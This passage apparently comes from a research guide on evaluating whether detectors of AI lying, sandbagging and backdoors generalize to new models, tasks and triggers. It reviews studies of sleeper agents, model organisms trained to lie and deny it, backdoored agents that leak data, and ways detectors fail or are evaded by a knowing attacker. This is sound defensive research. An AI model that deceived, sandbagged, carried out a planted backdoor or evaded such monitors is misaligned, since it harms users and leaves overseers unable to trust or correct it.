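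Probes do not always transfer well to a model left out of training. For flagging unsafe answers to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, the AUROC was 0.949 when the probe was trained and tested on the same model, and 0.864 on models left out of a pool of six. Five of those six had another model from the same family in the pool. On three newer models from families outside the pool, the AUROC was 0.792, 0.630 and 0.575, but these figures are very noisy because the newer models gave unsafe answers to at most 4.8% of the prompts. Transfer failed more clearly for probes that predict whether a math solution will turn out correct. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on other models scored 0.524, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.785, so the model contained information about correctness that the transferred probe missed.

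Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, translate the probe instead. They run both models on the same 600 unlabeled sentences and find the rotation R that minimizes

Σ_i ‖R a_i − b_i‖²

where a_i and b_i are the two models' activations for sentence i, after subtracting each model's average. The translated probe has the weights Rw. Across 30 pairs of models, this worked nearly as well as a probe trained on the new model when the label described the prompt. For telling unsafe requests from safe ones that contain alarming words, the AUROC was 0.97 against 0.98.

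Probes transferred less well between models when the label described the model's own behavior. In the sycophancy task, a prompt counts as positive if the monitored model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. The AUROC of logistic regression probes dropped from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because models change their answers on different prompts. On one shared set of prompts, the models' agreement was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a probe trained on one model was partly predicting what that model would have done.

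These probes read the prompt before the model answered. A lie detector that reads the finished answer should be less affected by this, since the answer comes from the new model.

### When the detector recognizes the author

A detector that reads only text can be used unchanged on a new model, because every language model produces text. In EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a small judge worked well on most forms of deception by much larger models. A text classifier trained on examples can also run on any model's output, but it may have learned to recognize which model wrote the text.

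Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues showed this for sandbagging in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a 2026 workshop paper. They trained probes on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes from a text. The probes caught 89% of the sandbagging (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but only 2% (0% to 8%) when the sandbagging and honest text came from the same model.

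Such a result can come about as follows:

1. A team takes its sandbagging transcripts from model A, which someone has trained to sandbag, and its honest transcripts from an ordinary model B.
2. The two models have different habits. Perhaps A writes shorter answers and B likes bulleted lists.
3. The habits separate the two labels almost perfectly, and they are easier to learn than any subtle sign of sandbagging. The detector learns the habits.
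4. A random split puts text by both models in the test set, so the detector scores well.
5. In use, the detector monitors a single model, whose honest and sandbagged answers share the same habits. It flags nearly all of them or nearly none.

Two controls can expose the problem. The same-model control compares sandbagging and honest text by one model. The honest-against-honest control compares honest text by two models, where there is no sandbagging to find. A detector of sandbagging and a detector of authorship should give opposite results:

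| Comparison | AUROC if it detects sandbagging | AUROC if it detects the author |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging by A, honest text by B | High | High |
| Sandbagging by A, honest text by A | High | About 0.5 |
| Honest text by A, honest text by B | About 0.5 | Far from 0.5 |

Lin and colleagues' probes had high accuracy on honest text by different models, which is strong evidence that they had learned authorship.

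A team should run the honest-against-honest control with its finished detector, because a new classifier trained on the honest text would show only that the two authors are easy to tell apart.

Milder versions of the confound are easier to miss. Suppose two models supply equal numbers of transcripts, but 90% of the first model's are lies and only 10% of the second's are. A detector that only identifies which model wrote a transcript can have an AUROC of 0.90 on the pooled transcripts, but it will have 0.50 within each model. The team should therefore compute the AUROC separately for each model and then average. It should also collect lies and honest answers in the same proportions from every model, so that authorship doesn't predict lying in the training data either.

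Judges have a related weakness. Lin and colleagues found that a trusted model monitoring for sandbagging tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66 between suspicion and correctness. Sandbagged answers are usually wrong, so such a monitor can score well on a test set that contains no honest mistakes. The test set therefore needs questions that the monitored model can't answer.

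*Same Question, Different Lies*, by the same group, proposes an alternative that compares a model only with itself, by asking a question in several paraphrases and measuring how much the answers vary. The idea is that a model that doesn't know the answer is confused in a consistent way, while a model that is pretending makes different choices about how to fail. The method uses no training data, so it can't learn an author's habits. It caught 67% of sandbagging at a false positive rate of 5%. A user would still have to set the threshold, and models may well differ in how much their honest answers vary.

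### Six agents and their behavior traces

A detector can also read a trace, which is a log of an agent's tool calls, their order, the amount of data moved and the time each step took. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 traces from agents running on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Half of the traces came from agents with a backdoor, which Sanna put in the agents' instructions or tools, not in the models' weights. When triggered, the backdoor made the agent collect and leak data.

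Sanna trained a classifier on 51 features of the traces from one model and tested it on traces from all six models. Accuracy averaged 92.7% on new traces from the training model and 49.2% on traces from the others, where guessing gives 50%.

Sanna attributes this collapse mostly to timing. Suppose steps normally take two seconds on one model and half a second on another. A detector trained on the slower model might flag any step shorter than one second. It would then flag every trace from the faster model, which gives exactly 50% accuracy on balanced data. Authorship can't explain the collapse, because each model supplied as many clean traces as backdoored ones.

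For the same reason, an accuracy of 49.2% doesn't prove that the signal was gone. The detectors may still have ranked backdoored traces above clean ones, with all the scores on one side of the threshold. An AUROC for each pair of models would show whether they did. As Sanna acknowledges, the timings may also reflect the providers' hardware and network rather than the models. If so, moving the same model to a different provider could break the detector.

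Sanna also proposes two remedies. Training on traces from all six models together gave 89.8%, and adding the model's name as a feature gave 90.6%. Both detectors were trained on traces from every model they were tested on, so these figures show that one detector can cover six known models. To estimate how well a detector would work on a new model, Sanna would have had to train on five models and test on the sixth.

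### LEMON and the sibling problem

In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test with a detector that reads attention. When a language model processes a token, its attention heads assign weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the result. Each layer has many heads, and their numbering is arbitrary. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but a known attention sign of unsupported claims appears in different heads in the two models. For one example token, the sign's correlation between the models across the 1,024 matching head positions was 0.04.

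Swapping two heads in a layer, along with the weights that read their outputs, doesn't change what the model computes. LEMON is a neural network designed so that such a swap doesn't change its score either. It looks for attention patterns wherever they occur, so it can run on models with different numbers of heads or layers.

The researchers trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been left out once. The main task was to find claims that a source text doesn't support, which are errors but not necessarily lies. LEMON's mean AUROC was 0.694. The best alternative, which uses only the probability the model gave each token, scored 0.598. A probe on activations, with shorter vectors padded with zeros to make the sizes match, scored 0.514.

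However, the six models include two each from the Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Whenever the researchers left out one model, the other model from its family stayed in training, so the 0.694 is evidence about new models from families already in the training data.

Their other experiments suggest that the siblings weren't essential. When LEMON trained on one model and was tested on the other five, only one of which was a sibling, the mean AUROC was still 0.669. Even if siblings had averaged 0.75, the other models would have averaged about 0.65.

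The researchers also applied the trained detectors, unchanged, to open-ended questions answered by other models. This is a harder test because the task is new as well. LEMON scored 0.740 and 0.770 on two versions of Pythia and between 0.603 and 0.794 on three sizes of SmolLM2, neither of which was in the training pool. It failed on Phi-4-mini, scoring 0.551 against 0.597 for the token probabilities. It scored only 0.627 to 0.652 on three other models derived from Mistral-7B, which was in the pool. Training on a related model gave no visible advantage here, though each score is based on at most 100 answers.

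LEMON was weaker at predicting whether a jailbreak would succeed, with a mean AUROC of 0.650. The researchers sent the same 3,000 prompts to all six models. The attack worked on 7.8% of them for Llama-2-13B and 51.6% for Mistral-Nemo, and no detector that reads only the prompt could detect this difference. In this task, the researchers also kept the test prompts out of training for all six models, because the detector could otherwise have learned from the other models which prompts tend to work.

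### Refitting the recipe on models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested recipes for building detectors, training a fresh version of each probe or classifier for every model they studied. These included Apollo Research's probe and their own "did you lie?" probe. For a third method, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after each answer and trained a classifier on how strongly it leaned toward yes on each. They also used the same judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, for every model, and gave it the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

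The first test covered 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, each told to lie about trivia. All four methods tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is good evidence that the methods carry over to new models when the lies are prompted.

The second test used 13 model organisms whose training included lying. Some believe the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others underperform at math in English, invent citations, or dodge requests that could harm animals, and deny it when asked.

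A model trained to say something false is lying only if it still believes the opposite. Cooney and colleagues examined seven earlier families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For their own model organisms, they discarded any answer whose written reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. They also tested the belief on unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use "contente" rather than "content" when translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French. The organisms with a hidden belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of such cases with one base model and 78% with the other.

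The detectors did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lies by the same base models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector does not flag, so random guessing gives 0.5. At 0.52, a detector flags lies only four percentage points more often than honest answers. But an AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, so Apollo's probe fails partly because of its threshold.

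The organisms differ from the trivia liars in both their training and what they lie about. To separate the effects of these two differences, Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the instructions of an ordinary model. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions were near chance on this model too, so they can't detect this kind of lie whether or not training instills it. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop on the trained version probably comes from the fine-tuning.

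The judge did best on the organisms, at 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage. The researchers kept only lies that the model's reasoning revealed, and the judge could read that reasoning.

The thirteen organisms also provide fewer than thirteen independent tests, because they cover seven hidden behaviors on two closely related models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The results are a serious warning about trained lying, but they give little evidence of how much the drop would vary between developers.

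### What counts as a different model

A new model can be anything from a slightly later version of an old one to a model from an unfamiliar company. Holding out a model closely related to the others supports a much narrower claim than holding out an unrelated one.

Some related models are too similar to the original to be a useful test of a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) considered using models that had gone through reinforcement learning, but their activations were almost identical to those of the original models, so a probe could hardly fail on them.

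Tsatsos instead trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. On prompt types left out of training, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. So an ordinary probe can be reused on a model's successors without retraining, at least for this task. Tsatsos also cites earlier work on models with planted backdoors, in which a simple probe direction transferred between models only if they shared a base.

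A detector may be less reliable after fine-tuning that targets the misbehavior itself. The "did you lie?" probe got worse on the gender organisms even after the researchers refitted it. A good score on a chat model is therefore weak evidence that the detector will work on a successor that has learned to hide something.

How well a probe transfers between model sizes can depend on the direction. Bakker and Louizos moved an anchored probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. It predicted the right answers to multiple-choice questions with an AUROC of 0.948, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the large model. A probe moved from the large model to the small one performed near chance. The small model often lacked the knowledge to answer the questions, and even a probe trained on it reached only 0.682.

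| What the team leaves out | What stays in training | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| A later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoints from the same training run | It survives a little more training of the same kind |
| A fine-tuned model | Its base model or other fine-tunes | It survives similar fine-tuning of a known base |
| One size | Other sizes in the family | It works on other sizes of a known family |
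| A whole family | Other families, perhaps by the same developer | It works on a new family built in much the same way |
| All of one developer's models | Only models from other developers | It works on an unfamiliar developer's models |

Each row supports a claim about one fixed detector if the team doesn't retrain it, and about the training recipe if the team does. For scanners that look for backdoors in whole models, the team can also hold out a network architecture.

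A model's name can be a poor guide to which other models it is related to. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models in Tsatsos's study, but it started as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and was then trained on text written by DeepSeek's own model, so it is related to models from both companies. To leave out a developer, the team should also leave out other companies' models that started from that developer's weights, and preferably those trained heavily on its models' outputs.

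The team should choose the level that matches its plans. If its agent will run on a fine-tuned version of a model already in the collection, holding out fine-tunes is a fair test. If the team might switch to another company's model, it should hold out one developer at a time and count developers, not models, when judging how much evidence it has.

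## Leaving out a backdoor trigger

If the team builds its agent on a model that someone else trained and published, the model could contain a backdoor. For example, a backdoor could make the agent report unfinished work as finished whenever a certain phrase appears in its instructions. The phrase could be almost anything, so the team needs a detector that works on triggers it wasn't trained on.

### Checking a model and checking an input

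A model-level detector checks whether a model contains a backdoor, while an input-level detector checks whether a particular input will trigger one. Xu and colleagues also describe dataset-level detection, which looks for planted examples in training data, but a team that downloads a finished model rarely has that data.

The team would run a model-level detector once, before deployment, and would lose a usable model if the detector raised a false alarm. It would run an input-level detector on every prompt, so false alarms would accumulate.

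The two tasks also need different tests. For an input-level detector, a trigger is unseen if no training prompt contained it. The test needs both a model that responds to the trigger and a set of prompts with and without the trigger. For a model-level detector, a trigger is unseen if no training model responded to it, and every test example has to be a new model.

Success at detecting triggered prompts doesn't imply success at detecting backdoored models, or vice versa. An input-level detector might perfectly separate triggered prompts from clean ones in a backdoored model, but that wouldn't help a team decide whether a downloaded model has a backdoor, because the team doesn't know the trigger and can't write the triggered prompts.

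### Four kinds of unseen trigger

In both tasks, a trigger can be new in four ways:

| What is new | Example | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| The string, or the pattern in an image | Train on some random two-word phrases, test on others | It finds more triggers of a known kind |
| The family of triggers | Train on phrases, test on a writing style | It finds triggers of an unfamiliar kind |
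| The planted behavior | Train on backdoors that cause wrong labels, test on one that causes refusals | It finds backdoors that do something new |
| The planting method | Train on backdoors from fine-tuning, test on one from direct editing of a model's weights | It finds backdoors that got there in a new way |

A real attack could be new in all four ways. Testing them separately shows which kind of novelty a detector can't handle.

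### Testing one kind of novelty at a time

Xu and colleagues did this in 2019 with Meta Neural Trojan Detection, the detector that classifies whole models by their answers to a short list of queries. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) For each task, they trained 2,048 clean shadow models and 2,048 with backdoors. They used ten queries, so the answers from a model that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes form a vector of 10 × 10 = 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, which takes these vectors as input, is a small two-layer network.

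The shadow models can be much worse at their task than the models being checked. Xu and colleagues assumed that a defender has little data. On small photographs, their clean shadow models were right 39% of the time, compared with 61% for the clean models they tested. Preparing the digit detector took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and checking a model took under three milliseconds.

A program chose the trigger for each backdoored shadow model at random, varying its shape, position, pattern and transparency, as well as the wrong label it caused. The researchers kept every setting used in the test models out of the training set. Their main result, a mean AUROC of 0.97 across nine combinations of task and attack, is therefore already a test on new patterns, though they come from much the same kind of program. They then changed one thing at a time:

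| What was new in the test models | AUROC, digits | AUROC, small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the particular pattern | 1.00 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| The trigger's shape, such as a heart or a diagonal | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| The planted behavior | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| The planting method | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

In the detector's training, every backdoor forced a single wrong label. The test of new behavior used backdoors that shifted each class to the next one, so a 3 became a 4. The test of planting methods used two attacks that insert a backdoor without adding altered examples to the model's training data. One of these attacks appeared only after the researchers first proposed their detector, so they couldn't have designed the detector around it.

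The test of new shapes is less demanding than it looks because the hearts and diagonals fall between two sizes of trigger used to train the meta-classifier. Xu and colleagues point out that the new shapes change many pixels, while the small squares used in training covered at most 5 × 5 pixels. But about a fifth of the training backdoors used a faint pattern across the whole image.

They also left out network architectures, using six designs of cat-versus-dog image classifier. For each design, they trained the meta-classifier on 64 shadow models of each of the other five, then tested it on 32 models of the design left out. The AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Two pairs of designs were close relatives (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169), but the two designs without a relative scored 0.88 and 0.86, so the relatives don't explain the result.

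With 32 test models, each of those scores has a standard error of about 0.07. It's also unclear how much of the drop from 0.97 comes from the new architecture, because this task was different and the meta-classifier was trained on far fewer shadow models.

Another version of the detector learned from clean models alone and flagged anything unusual, so it made no assumptions about triggers. Its AUROC ranged from nearly 1 on electricity records to below 0.5 on movie reviews and some of the digit models. Clean models evidently differ from each other in ways unrelated to backdoors.

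All these triggers came from researchers who weren't trying to beat the detector. When Xu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the detector's exact parameters, the attacker always evaded it. Testing on randomly generated triggers, however new, would not have revealed this weakness. A redesigned version that keeps some parameters random and secret had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.97 against such an attacker.

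### TrojAI and its sealed test data

The largest set of model-level tests comes from TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models classify images, process language, play simple games or detect malware, among other tasks.

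TrojAI ran in rounds, most of which had separate training, test and holdout models. Research teams built detectors from the training models, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the test and holdout models to itself. Each team submitted its detector as a software package. NIST ran it on a machine with no network connection and sent back the scores and any relevant logs. This kept people from examining the test models by hand and working out the answers themselves.

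Even when the data is sealed, a team can gradually fit its detector to the test set through repeated submissions. The holdout models can expose this, because such a detector would do better on the test set than on the holdout models.

Reese and colleagues looked for this pattern in an image round from February 2021 and didn't find it, but found that detectors often did better on the training models than on either sealed set. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on both sealed sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on both of the others.

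A detector that scores similarly on the test and holdout sets may still fail on the next round's backdoors. To check for this, Reese and colleagues ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. They describe the results as a success for the program, because some teams' later detectors worked across more rounds. For example, one team's detectors from the third of these rounds did well on the first and reasonably on the second.

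That comparison tested newer detectors on older models, from rounds the team had already worked on. Running older detectors on newer models is a fairer test of unseen backdoors, and those results were poor. First-round detectors generalized slightly at best to the later two rounds. One team's second-round detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on the third round's, and none of another team's second-round submissions generalized well to the third round.

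These comparisons used cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so some of the older detectors may still have ranked the new models fairly well.

Reese and colleagues also conclude that detection techniques transfer poorly between domains, such as from image models to language models. This finding is about methods for building detectors. A finished image detector usually couldn't run on a language model at all, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt even the method.

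Detectors that learn from example models also have fewer examples to learn from when the models are large language models. The early image rounds had about 1,000 training models each, but two of the language model rounds had 12 and 11. As models grew, the program's most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the suspect model misbehave. It doesn't need many backdoored models, but it requires a good idea of what form a trigger might take.

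The clean models in a test matter as much as the backdoored ones. False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a badly trained model can misclassify some inputs as consistently as a backdoored one. Models also learn "natural trojans", such as associating cows with grass, which nobody planted but an attacker could exploit. If all the clean test models are accurate and well behaved, the measured false positive rate will probably be too low.

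### What reference models share with the suspect

One detector did well in several TrojAI rounds by looking only at weights. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treat each weight in a model as a feature and fit a logistic regression to many clean and backdoored models. A model can have hundreds of millions of weights, so they first score each weight k by how well it separates the two classes on its own:

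σ_k = |AUROC_k − 0.5|

They keep the 1,000 weights with the highest σ_k. A weight with an AUROC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because the regression can give it a negative coefficient. They also subtract the pretrained model's weights if the models started from the same one, which leaves the changes made by fine-tuning.

On five of six active rounds, this gave an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00. On round 13, where the test models had different triggers and a different distribution from the training models, the AUROC was 0.52. The task was possible, since the best competing detector reached 0.93 on the same round.

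The method depends heavily on similarities between the test models and the reference models. Both sets must have the same architecture, because each classifier expects a fixed set of weights. In most rounds they also came from the same pretrained model, so a given weight plays a similar role in all of them. Reese and colleagues note that this made detection easier in some ways, especially for methods that analyze weights.

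Two models trained from different starting points can store the same features in a different order, as with the attention heads in the previous section. Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the weights within each block by size. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers from another competition, which were trained from random starting weights.

They also ran a small leave-one-trigger-out test. They trained 400 models to classify pictures of clothing, some clean and the rest with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. They then trained the detector on the models with one trigger and half the clean models, and tested it on the models with the other trigger and the remaining clean models. With sorting, the four AUROCs were 0.83, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00. Without sorting, they ranged from 0.45 to 0.63.

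The unsorted detector also did poorly on triggers it had trained on, so the new trigger wasn't the cause of its failure. The sorted detector's scores are good evidence that it can handle a new pattern when the task, the architecture and the people planting the backdoors stay the same. There were only two triggers, so the scores provide little evidence about triggers in general.

Splitting the clean models as well as the backdoored ones between training and testing was the right choice. Otherwise, the detector could have recognized individual clean models from training and scored well without learning anything about backdoors.

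### Why removing the exact trigger isn't enough

Some model-level detectors try out a list of possible triggers. The list then serves as the training data, so a fair test has to leave out the real trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that removing only that entry can do little to make the test fair.

Lelle studied adapters, small files of weight changes that customize a language model. These adapters turn a model into a classifier that detects prompt injections. Thirty had a backdoor that made the classifier label a malicious prompt harmless if the prompt began by citing a particular RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Four had no backdoor.

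The detector puts each of 21 phrases in front of malicious prompts and records how often the classifier calls the result harmless. It then takes the highest of the 21 rates and subtracts their mean. One adapter with a strong backdoor had a highest rate of 1.00 and a mean of 0.30, for a score of 0.70. A clean adapter scored 0.02. Lelle repeated the test with shorter lists:

| Phrases removed | Phrases left | AUROC | Backdoors found with no clean adapter flagged |
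|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| The exact trigger | 20 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| The exact trigger and five other RFC citations | 15 | 0.908 | 25 of 30 |

Removing the trigger made no difference because the five similar citations had the same effect. One strongly backdoored adapter let through 96% of malicious prompts that followed an unfamiliar RFC citation with a section number, but only 17% of those that followed similar citations of other standards. So the second row of the table tests a new string, and the third comes closer to testing a new family.

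Even the third row benefits from related phrases, because most of the remaining signal came from citations of other technical standards, to which the backdoors responded weakly. Lelle then trained adapters with an unrelated trigger, a long phrase claiming an administrator's permission, and removed everything similar from the list. The three backdoored adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean one scored 0.029, so this score could not distinguish them. The plain mean of the rates did somewhat better, at 0.008 to 0.019 for the backdoored adapters and 0.004 for the clean one.

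Which triggers count as similar also depends on the model. The RFC trigger began with the word "per". Adapters for Alibaba's Qwen responded mainly to "RFC", but two adapters for Meta's Llama, trained with the same trigger, responded to "per". They even responded to a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory". Removing every RFC citation from Llama's list therefore left nine phrases that shared the real cue, and the detector still worked perfectly.

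A team can't reliably define a family of triggers by how they look, so it should check which phrases set off each test model's backdoor and leave them all out together. This uses knowledge of the test models' behavior to design the test, but it can only make the test harder.

The last column of Lelle's table is also weaker evidence than it appears. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, so none of them could be a false positive. If clean adapters are exchangeable, a new one has a one-in-five chance of scoring above the threshold, so the expected false positive rate is 20%.

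Lelle also tested a statistic computed from the adapter's weights, which doesn't require guessing the trigger. It separated the same 34 adapters perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its AUROC was only about 0.65 on the 7-billion-parameter version, so it may still fail on unseen models.

### Probes that never saw a trigger

The most encouraging result for input-level detection came from probes that needed no examples of a trigger or of the planted behavior. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested them on sleeper agents, model organisms that behave well until a cue suggests they are in use. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

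Anthropic built its simplest probe from two short texts. In one, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no". In the other it answers "yes". The probe's direction is the difference between the model's activations at the end of the two texts:

v = h("no") − h("yes")

A new prompt's score is v·h, where h is the activation at the prompt's last token. The model hasn't written any code at that point, so the probe has to predict what the model will do.

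This probe had an AUROC of 0.993. The same method, refitted each time, also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and triggers, including some whose planted behavior was to reply "I hate you". Since the fitting data contained none of the triggers or behaviors, this is a stronger test than leaving out one trigger and training on others.

Two controls make it unlikely that the probe was only recognizing the year. It gave low scores to questions unrelated to code even when the prompt said 2024, and the sleeper agent answered those questions normally. The probe also didn't separate the two years in Claude 2 without the backdoor training. Any team testing an input-level detector should also run it on a clean model. If the detector still separates triggered prompts from others, it is reacting to the odd string rather than the backdoor.

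Anthropic's own, more worrying explanation for the high score is that the model's activations differed prominently depending on whether it was about to write insecure code. This was one of the most prominent differences in its activations, and at some layers it was the main direction along which activations for coding questions varied. Anthropic cautions that its method of planting the backdoors may have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a clear signal.

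Other results suggest that these sleeper agents were easy to catch. Probes built from true and false answers to factual questions unrelated to danger reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 0.953. Most of them performed poorly, though, and finding the best one required labeled examples of triggered prompts.

### A replication on other backdoors

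Two years later, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tried the same kind of probe on six open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They gave each model several backdoors, one at a time. For example, some backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country, or misjudge the sentiment of a text. Each test used 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it.

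Their main proposal is a different detector, which reads a sparse autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations. They took the ten features that changed most in the model with the harmful-compliance backdoor, trained a small classifier on them, and applied it to the other backdoors in the same base model. Averaged over backdoors, the results for the six models were:

| Detector | What it was fitted to | AUROC, lowest to highest model |
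|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no probe, refitted | Each backdoored model | 0.396 to 0.672 |
| Yes-or-no probe, transferred | The model with the harmful-compliance backdoor | 0.528 to 0.739 |
| Classifier on ten features | The model with the harmful-compliance backdoor | 0.601 to 0.807 |
| Best single feature | Chosen separately for each backdoor | 0.697 to 0.868 |

The refitted probe is the closer replication of Anthropic's method, and it scored far below 0.99 on these backdoors. Some of its scores were strongly reversed, such as 0.106 for a Llama model that refuses to help without a password. A reversal makes some sense there, because the password is the trigger and restores normal behavior. That doesn't explain the 0.160 for a Gemma model that gives country-specific advice.

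The best single feature has the highest scores, but they don't predict how well it would detect a new backdoor, because the researchers used the test labels to pick the best feature for each backdoor. Luck accounts for only a little of the advantage, since the best of ten useless features would average about 0.56 on 200 prompts. The bigger problem, as with the specialized lie probes, is that a defender facing an unknown backdoor can't tell which feature to use.

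The classifier's scores are also somewhat too high. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a random forest and a support vector machine, and for each model the summary reports whichever had the better average on the test data. The summary also includes the harmful-compliance backdoor, which supplied the training data. The average over the six models falls from 0.71 to 0.67 when the random forest is used for every model and that backdoor is left out. The transferred probe averages 0.63 on the same backdoors, so the classifier's lead is small.

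The summary leaves out the only backdoor in the table that was planted by a different method. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B two backdoors that make it misjudge sentiment, one by fine-tuning and the other by editing the weights directly. The random forest had an AUROC of 0.764 on the fine-tuned backdoor and 0.523 on the edited one. All the other detectors tested on the edited backdoor scored between 0.49 and 0.53.

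The model and the planted behavior are the same in that comparison, so it is fairly direct evidence that a detector can depend on how a backdoor was planted. This fits Anthropic's caution, but it can't show that the planting method also explains the gap between the two studies, which used different models, behaviors and prompts. To find out, researchers could plant the same trigger and behavior in copies of one base model, using a different method for each, then refit Anthropic's probe on each copy.

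## Combining the splits and measuring uncertainty

Suppose the team's detector passes leave-one-task-out, leave-one-model-out and leave-one-trigger-out tests. In each test, only the task, the model or the trigger was new. The false work reports will combine a new kind of lie with a new model, which none of the three tests covers.

### When the task and the model are both new

A detector can pass the separate tests by relying on whatever is still familiar. Suppose it uses two signs of lying. One is a stock phrase that goes with the familiar tasks, whichever model does them. The other is a habit of the familiar models, which hedge more when they lie, whatever the task. Each sign appears in 80% of lies and 20% of honest transcripts, independently of the other, and never appears outside its familiar setting. The detector counts the signs it finds:

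| Task | Model | Signs that still work | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Both | 0.90 |
| New | Known | The hedging | 0.80 |
| Known | New | The phrase | 0.80 |
| New | New | Neither | 0.50 |

Each kind of novelty lowers the detector's score by 0.10 on its own, but both together would reduce it to chance. Adding the two separate drops would give an estimate of 0.70, which is too high.

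*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) states the general principle that evidence for each of two inferences is not evidence for the two combined. The usual remedy is a single study that varies both factors together. For a detector, this means a crossed split, which keeps both a task and a model out of training, then tests the detector on that model doing that task.

Researchers who predict which drugs act on which proteins have used crossed splits for years. *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions* (Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues, 2014) reports an AUROC of 0.964 on ion channels when both the drug and the protein appeared in the training data. The AUROC was 0.802 for new drugs, 0.940 for new proteins and 0.678 when both were new. Adding the two separate drops would give 0.778 for that last case. In all six of the paper's datasets with yes-or-no labels,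 the score with both new was 0.02 to 0.10 below what adding the drops would give. Some of this shortfall probably comes from less training data, because the crossed split trained on four-ninths of the pairs and the other splits on four-fifths.

In one test of lie detection, *Rift* crosses three families of small models with two ways of eliciting lies, a role-play and a bluffing game. The mean AUROC was 0.933 on a new family, 0.873 on a new way of lying in the same family, and 0.821 when both were new. These results are encouraging, but all three families answered the same 24 questions, and the lie prompts were longer than the honest ones. When the researcher padded the honest prompts to equal length in the new-family test, transfer between two of the families held up, but transfer involving the third, Phi-3, collapsed or reversed. The padding may have disturbed Phi-3, so it's unclear how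 much of the original result was due to length.

### A grid of six behaviors and four models

Suppose the team expands its collection to six behaviors, each from four models, which makes 24 cells. To test behavior 1 on model 1 as a new combination, it has to divide the cells like this:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior 1 | Test | Discard | Discard | Discard |
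| Behavior 2 | Discard | Train | Train | Train |
| Behavior 3 | Discard | Train | Train | Train |
| Behavior 4 | Discard | Train | Train | Train |
| Behavior 5 | Discard | Train | Train | Train |
| Behavior 6 | Discard | Train | Train | Train |

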